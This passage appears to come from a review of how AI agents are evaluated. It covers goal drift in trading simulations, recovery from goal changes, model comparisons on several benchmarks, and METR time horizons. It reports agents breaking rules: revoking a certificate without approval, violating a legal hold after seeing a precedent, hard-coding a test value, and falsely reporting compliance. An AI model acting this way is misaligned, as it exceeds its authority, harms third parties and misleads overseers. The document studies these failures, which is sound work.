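The harder setting always used the more explicit prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift through actions in any of 240 runs, even after a temporary phase of more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini did worst and drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones they shouldn't have. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost no wrong stocks after the switch when there was no outside pressure, but it sold fewer of its old ones the longer the temporary phase lasted.

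#### Copying the pattern so far

Having the original instructions far back in the record doesn't by itself explain why the models drifted. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared.

Arike and colleagues then kept the original user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with random sentences. A model that continued this pattern would write more nonsense and be unable to trade. Drift rose as the number of nonsense replies grew, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do worst here too. This suggests that models imitate the behavior attributed to them in the conversation, even when the instructions call for something else. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive.

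An agent's correct decisions can also set a misleading pattern for later ones. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), 13 open models work through queues of ten items, such as files to delete. The seventh item is off limits, for example because of a legal hold. In one version of the queue, the third item looks like the seventh, but the model is allowed to act on it. Correctly acting on the third item makes a model more likely to violate the rule on the seventh, and recently released models are susceptible too.

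#### Drift inherited from another model

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them kept to the profit goal over 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. Every model inherited the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so the results may partly reflect quirks of that one run.

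When the inherited record also included a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested their new money correctly but kept the old stocks, so their stated goals would not have revealed the drift.

Some of the models' drift may come from a misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini did much better in the first takeover test with a prompt that made explicit that the budget included stocks it already held. The other models improved only slightly or not at all, so unclear wording doesn't explain most of their drift.

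The results also depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, Menon and colleagues told the models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the most serious cases first. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini in this setting, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A drift score measures how closely a model keeps to its stated goal, whatever that goal is, and many people would prefer a model that drifted from this goal.

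A benchmark that starts every episode with a clean record will miss drift that an agent inherits from another agent's transcript. Testers can look for it by starting some episodes from a flawed transcript and scoring every step, as Menon and colleagues did. This matters most when one agent continues another's work on a long job.

### Goals that change midway

When a user changes the goal, an agent that keeps pursuing the old one is making a mistake. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents handle such changes with 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and airlines. Many of the tasks list several goals in order, such as proving one's identity, reviewing transactions and then disputing a charge. A simulated user moves from one goal to the next, and the agent can't see the list.

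If the user introduces the new goal at turn $\tau$, the benchmark records three recovery times:

$$\text{ack}=t_{\text{ack}}-\tau\qquad\text{tool}=t_{\text{tool}}-\tau\qquad\text{outcome}=t_{\text{outcome}}-\tau$$

Here $t_{\text{ack}}$ is the turn when the agent first acknowledges the new goal, $t_{\text{tool}}$ is when it first calls a relevant tool, and $t_{\text{outcome}}$ is when it achieves the goal. If the user changes the goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5. An agent that kept working on the old request until turn 30 and then completed the new one could leave the same final database.

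A change of goal counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the customer to a human. On the newly written retail tasks, two models with almost equal scores had very different recovery rates.

| New retail tasks | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 50.7% | 51.3% |
| Score for correct actions | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| Goal changes recovered | 88.0% | 53.5% |
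| Goal changes ending in a transfer | 12.0% | 45.1% |

The overall score is a weighted average of correct actions, correct behaviour and information given to the customer, not the share of tasks completed. A reader who saw only this score would judge the two models equal. But the difference in recovery is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 goal changes for GPT-4o and 71 for Gemini.

Recoveries and transfers to a human together account for all of GPT-4o's goal changes and 98.6% of Gemini's, so speed explains little of this difference. When Gemini failed to recover, it had almost always transferred the customer. A transfer may frustrate the customer, or it may be the right decision when the agent can't help.

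Recovery also doesn't require success. An agent that says "Of course, let's look at that charge" and then fails to file the dispute has recovered by this definition. The models' recovery rates also don't cover the same set of events, because a model judge identifies goal changes by reading the transcripts. On the same retail tasks, the number of changes ranged from 50 to 134 among the three main models.

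In an example from Rana and colleagues, the customer asks GPT-4o in the first message to unlock a card and then dispute a charge. Because the customer gave both goals at the start, GPT-4o's move from one to the other is weak evidence that it can adapt to an unexpected change. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that their users often signal goal changes explicitly.

The time an agent takes to achieve a goal would be more informative, provided that testers also report how often it never does. Suppose one agent achieves half of the new goals after two turns and never achieves the rest, while another achieves all of them after three. The average time over completed goals makes the first agent look better.

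### Whether only the outcome matters

How a model reached the goal doesn't matter when the final check covers everything that anyone cares about. Nobody is worse off if a model visits the kitchen before it finds the plant, or if an agent writes a message and calls a tool at the same time but still gives the customer the correct refund.

The argument for judging only the outcome is much less convincing when the person who wants the result is not the person the rule protects. In Unfinished-Bench, the rules protect people such as customers who have opted out of messages and colleagues whose work depends on a shared system. The user has no authority to waive those rules. In one run, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B revoked a security certificate without the required approval, and all nine services that relied on it stopped connecting properly. Those failures are also part of the outcome, but a check limited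 to the requested change would miss them. Test designers can add more conditions to the final check, but they can't foresee everything an agent might damage.

Success on one task is also a poor guide to the next if the agent used a method that won't work again. The empty agent's 38% on the airline tasks would be no use to an airline whose customers mostly make permitted requests. Code that treats 7 as a special case passes the test but leaves the customer with a broken function. Anyone who delegates hundreds of tasks to an agent because of its score needs its method to work when nobody is checking.

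Users often can't see the outcome themselves, so they rely on the agent's report. In about a third of the violations judged in Lee and colleagues' study, the agent falsely reported that it had complied.

Only some violations should cancel a success. Cao and colleagues use six checks that treat a misstatement about a fare as seriously as an unauthorised refund, and they suggest weighting violations by risk instead. An unauthorised payment should turn a success into a failure, since the organisation may have to recover the money. A separate count beside the score is enough for a formatting error that affected nobody.

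## Comparing model families and sizes

People often use goal-achievement scores to decide which model to use or whether a larger one is worth the money, but two tests from autumn 2026 support different choices. In ToolTurns, a conversation test, the best open models (whose weights anyone can download) score within about two points of the best closed one, and size makes little difference. In EmbodiedLab, where a model controls a robot arm, three closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI score far higher than the rest.

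### Nine models in conversation

Gholami and colleagues start each ToolTurns dialogue with a request that leaves out something the model needs. In one, the user has heard that a big game is coming up and asks when it is. The simulated user has the missing details (the Los Angeles Lakers, the NBA and October) but mentions them only if the model asks. The model can call 48 functions, including basketball data and web search. At each step it calls a function, asks the user a question, or calls "finish" to deliver its answer. The simulated user then writes a follow-up request based on the conversation, and later a second one. The full test has 2,620 such problems and 11,004 functions.

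| Model | Requests resolved | All three resolved | Opening request | Second follow-up | Dialogue quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B, open) | 67.9% | 37.7% | 74.1% | 64.8% | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 (31B, open) | 67.5% | 36.4% | 73.5% | 63.5% | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 64.5% | 33.9% | 67.7% | 62.0% | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6 (27B, open) | 61.0% | 29.0% | 65.8% | 60.1% | 0.709 |
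| Qwen3.5 (397B, open) | 60.9% | 29.3% | 67.6% | 57.5% | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 25.1% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56.3% | 26.0% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS (120B, open) | 55.2% | 24.9% | 65.2% | 49.0% | 0.693 |

Opus 4.8 leads GLM-5.2 by 1.7 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, so the lead is probably real but small. This doesn't show that open models have nearly caught up, because the other three closed models are OpenAI's cheaper "mini" versions, and Gholami and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had already released.

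Among the five open models, the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values, shown in billions in the table) is a poor predictor of success, with a rank correlation of only 0.2. Gemma 4 did as well as GLM-5.2, which is 24 times its size, and Qwen3.6 matched a Qwen model almost 15 times larger.

However, this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because it comes from only five models from four developers. The two Qwen models belong to different generations, and comparing their total parameter counts can be misleading. Judging by its full name, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the larger model uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the smaller model's 27 billion. A better test would compare several sizes from the same generation of one family.

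All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request. Most of the drop came at the first follow-up, and Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.6 recovered by about three points at the second, so losing track of the conversation may not fully explain the decline. The judge may also account for some of it. It is given only the function calls for the current request, so it may mark a fact the model looked up earlier as made up. Gholami and colleagues haven't measured how much this lowers the scores.

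The follow-ups also differ between models because the simulated user bases them on each model's answers. A model that answers the opening request more fully may get a harder second question.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of agents that repeat failed calls, describes a similar problem. Larger models make rarer and harder mistakes, so testing each model on its own mistakes would confuse the effect of model size with the effect of difficulty. The study therefore gives every model the same items. In ToolTurns, only the opening requests are the same for every model, and on those the top three models score within 1.2 points of each other.

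The judge also graded each dialogue for quality, including consistency, efficiency and correctness. GPT-5.4-mini had the best quality score but the second-lowest success rate. It made 3.6 function calls per dialogue, the fewest of any model, and the quality score gives credit for efficiency whether or not the user gets an answer. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between quality and success is only 0.23.

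### Seven models with a robot arm

In EmbodiedLab, Gao and colleagues give a model a laboratory bench and a goal but no procedure. To find the focal length of a lens, for example, the model has to set up the apparatus with a robotic arm, read the instruments through cameras and decide when it has enough readings. It can submit only one answer. A run succeeds if the answer is accurate, genuine readings support it, and the model has put the bench back in order.

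The process score gives partial credit for milestones such as taking a first valid reading. For the five design tasks, Gao and colleagues also compare the model's design with the best known design, which scores 1.

| Model | Success rate | Process score (0–100) | Design score (0–1) | Output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 64.4 | 0.55 | 151,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7% | 62.5 | 0.30 | 31,300 |
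| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.7% | 53.9 | 0.26 | 53,200 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 35.1 | 0.08 | 257,400 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.6% | 32.9 | 0.03 | 301,800 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.9% | 17.5 | 0.07 | 523,200 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3 | 0.00 | 243,700 |

The success rates are consistent with two runs per task, or 70 per model. If so, Opus 5.5 succeeded in only four more runs than GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the top three models and the others is much harder to explain by chance.

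On a scale where a successful run scores 100, failed runs earn average partial credit of 38 to 42 points for each of the top three models, 27 to 29 for DeepSeek and Kimi, and 15 to 16 for Qwen and GLM. The top three models therefore get about equally far when they fail, although they succeed at different rates.

Much of the gap between models comes from how well they handle objects. On five of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 20% of the time and DeepSeek and Kimi never did. When a program carried out every operation for them, their success rates rose to 90%, 80% and 70% respectively. On a larger set of 27 tasks, all three calculated the right answer at least 96% of the time when given the instrument readings as text. The main ranking would therefore be a poor guide for a laboratory whose instruments already take commands from software.

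### AdventureGame in 2025

The AdventureGame results from 2025 cover much older models, but they include several sizes of the same model. The table shows the ten models in the revised version. Clemscore is the combined score that penalises aborted episodes twice.

| Model | All-goals rate | Mean achievement ratio | Aborted episodes | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.2% | 90.5% | 2.1% | 86.4 |
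| o3-mini | 79.2% | 85.9% | 13.2% | 68.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 75.9% | 6.2% | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.2% | 66.8% | 10.8% | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.5% | 64.8% | 14.6% | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.3% | 64.4% | 7.5% | 40.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.8% | 47.5% | 44.6% | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 25.0% | 47.8% | 52.1% | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.2% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 35.7% | 60.1% | 8.2 |

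Jordan and colleagues conclude that performance increases with model size. The Llama 3.1 series supports this most clearly: the 70-billion-parameter model achieved all goals more than twice as often as the 8-billion one. Part of this advantage came from keeping to the reply format. On the easy deliveries, the program aborted 6 of the smaller model's 16 episodes. When the record began with ready-made moves in the right format, the program aborted none, and the model's success rate rose from 37.5% to 50.0%.

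Going from 70 to 405 billion parameters brought no such gain. In the first version of the test, the larger model had a lower clemscore (31.7 against 41.4) because the program aborted more of its episodes. Jordan and colleagues report that it still produced more successful actions than o3-mini, which had the highest clemscore. Its low score therefore reflects trouble with the reply format more than a weak ability to act in the house.

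Qwen2.5-72B also scored below Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller model with extra training on code. Two newer models scored below older models of the same size, with Llama 3.3 below Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-72B below Qwen2-72B. With 144 episodes per model, all three differences could be due to chance.

Training a model to reason didn't guarantee a good result. In the first version of the test, the reasoning model o3-mini ranked highest, but Sky-T1-32B, an open reasoning model, ranked lowest, with 71.1% of its episodes aborted.

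Claude 3.7 Sonnet's all-goals rate was 39 points higher than the best open model's. In ToolTurns, the gap between the best closed and open models was 1.7 points. The two tests measure different skills and have no models in common, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed.

### Exploration and success

Models differ in AdventureGame partly because some explore more of the house than others. Jordan and colleagues found that the better models discovered more of the objects they needed. Even the larger models tended not to enter new rooms, especially after seeing something similar to their target, such as a side table when the target was a table.

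Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. The models move around a grid and discover what a square contains only by stepping on it. Some squares hold tasks, and many tasks require the model to complete others first. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so a model can't guess their order or location.

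In this test, exploring means looking for new squares, and exploiting means going to a known task that is ready to complete. At each step, a program works out which of the two makes sense:

- If no known task is ready, the model should explore.
- If the final goal is ready, or the model has seen the whole map, it should exploit.
- Otherwise, either is acceptable.

A move is an error if it brings the model no closer to any useful square. But when there are several useful squares, a model could walk back and forth forever and always be getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also calculate a "stale score" for the moves since the model last made progress:

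$$S_t=c_t+e_t+n_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of independent loops in the path, $e_t$ counts the third and later uses of each connection between squares, and $n_t$ counts the third and later visits to each square. When there are several useful squares, a move that raises $S_t$ is an error even if it brings the model closer to one of them. For example, a model that circles four familiar squares makes an error when it closes the loop and another when it completes a second lap.

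The exploration error rate is the number of exploration errors divided by the number of steps on which exploring was required or acceptable. The exploitation error rate is defined the same way for exploitation. Across the 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success ($R^2=0.947$), and the logarithm of the exploitation error rate accounted for 0.6%.

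This suggests that the weaker models failed mainly because they didn't find what they needed, not because they misused what they had found. But some of the correlation is built into the task, because a model can't complete a task it hasn't found, and one that gets stuck keeps making exploration errors until it runs out of steps.

Experiments on individual models are better evidence. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 four versions of the prompt. The version that told it to prioritise unvisited squares produced the fewest exploration errors and the highest success rate. They also tried adding an organised summary of what the model had already seen, including a list of reachable squares it had not visited.

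| Model | Success without summary | Success with summary | Exploration error without | Exploration error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 92.6% | 0.297 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 88.9% | 0.172 | 0.030 |

The summary contained no new information, so much of the original shortfall probably came from trouble keeping track of the map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. But the list of unvisited squares may also have prompted the models to explore, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

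Other tests also suggest that exploration is a weakness. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents have to find the item someone refers to in a conversation. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened before the agent had found the right item. Once an agent had found it, it chose correctly in 87% to 91% of cases. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple explore-then-exploit programs consistently beat the language models it tested. In one task, the models often settled on a local maximum early and spent most of their remaining attempts on nearby points. In 80% of runs on EmbodiedLab's design tasks, the model measured at most one design.

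Easy tasks can hide these differences. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six web agents. When the number of similar but wrong items rose from one to three, the two strongest agents kept about 90% of their exploration success, while the other four lost 26% to 49%.

More exploration isn't always better. *DataClawBench* (2026), a test of financial data analysis, found that the length of exploration only weakly predicted useful progress, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus spent many steps on trial and error. In the grid test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of an episode Gemini kept visiting new squares while Claude tended to head straight for the goal.

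### What makes comparisons unreliable

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Names such as "mini" and "nano" suggest how models within a family rank by size, but one developer's "mini" model may be larger than another's standard model. Most evidence about how size affects scores therefore comes from open models.

Models also differ in how much they reason before acting. Gao and colleagues used each developer's default setting, and Qwen3.8-Max wrote almost 17 times as many tokens per run as GPT-6 Astra. Their results show how the models perform at default settings, but not how they would perform with the same token budget. In ToolTurns, all five open models reasoned before acting, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini have no reasoning mode. Part of the open models' advantage over these two may therefore come from reasoning.

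The interface can matter more than the choice of model. The summary in the grid test raised GPT-4.1's success rate by almost 30 points, about twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in EmbodiedLab. When Gao and colleagues gave the four weaker models ready-made skills for grasping and placing objects, their success rates on the 30 measurement tasks rose by 10 to 27 points. The best of the four then matched the rate GPT-6 Astra achieved without those skills.

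Task names can affect how models rank. Park and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on maps with random task names and on the same kind of maps with tasks named after steps in a pasta recipe. With the meaningful names, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% while Gemini's stayed at 25%, which reversed their order, although there were few episodes.

Strict format rules can make a capable model look weak. In 56.1% of its ToolTurns dialogues, GPT-OSS-120B gave an answer as plain text instead of calling "finish", which left the request open. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of agents in several languages, describes a competent model that looked broken because of a faulty parser. It recommends publishing every main score with the share of replies the parser can't read, and leaving a model unranked if that share is above about 20%. Applying the same limit to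 aborted episodes would remove the bottom four models from the AdventureGame table, as well as Llama-3.1-405B from the first version. That would be too strict in some cases, because episodes that reach the turn limit also count as aborted.

A model may also have trained on the test's own tasks or very similar ones. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compares two ways of training a model for ALFWorld, the household test. After training only on completing tasks, the model repeated actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. After training that also rewarded exploration, it repeated actions 24.9% of the time and recovered from 20.1% of errors. It also coped better with altered versions of the tasks. A high score on familiar tasks can therefore come partly from memorised sequences of actions. AdventureGame's invented words help detect this, since a memorised command won't work when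 the word for "put" is "aphon".

### Time horizons

Success rates stop distinguishing models as they approach 100%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale without a fixed upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the chance of success can be written as

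$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the chance is 50%. With $\beta=1$ and a horizon of 8 hours, the model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The same formula shows why short tasks don't separate strong models. Again with $\beta=1$, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 96% of half-hour tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon would succeed on 98%. On 24-hour tasks, their success rates would be 33% and 50%.

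METR (2026) estimated in January that measured horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Estimating a time horizon still requires tasks that models fail. In its January analysis, METR acknowledged that its test had relatively few of these left. This made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it had become very hard to distinguish levels of capability in that range. The November update added much longer tasks.

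The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

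Time horizons are also weak evidence of how well a model does work that a program can't check. A model that can complete half of all day-long programming tasks may still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
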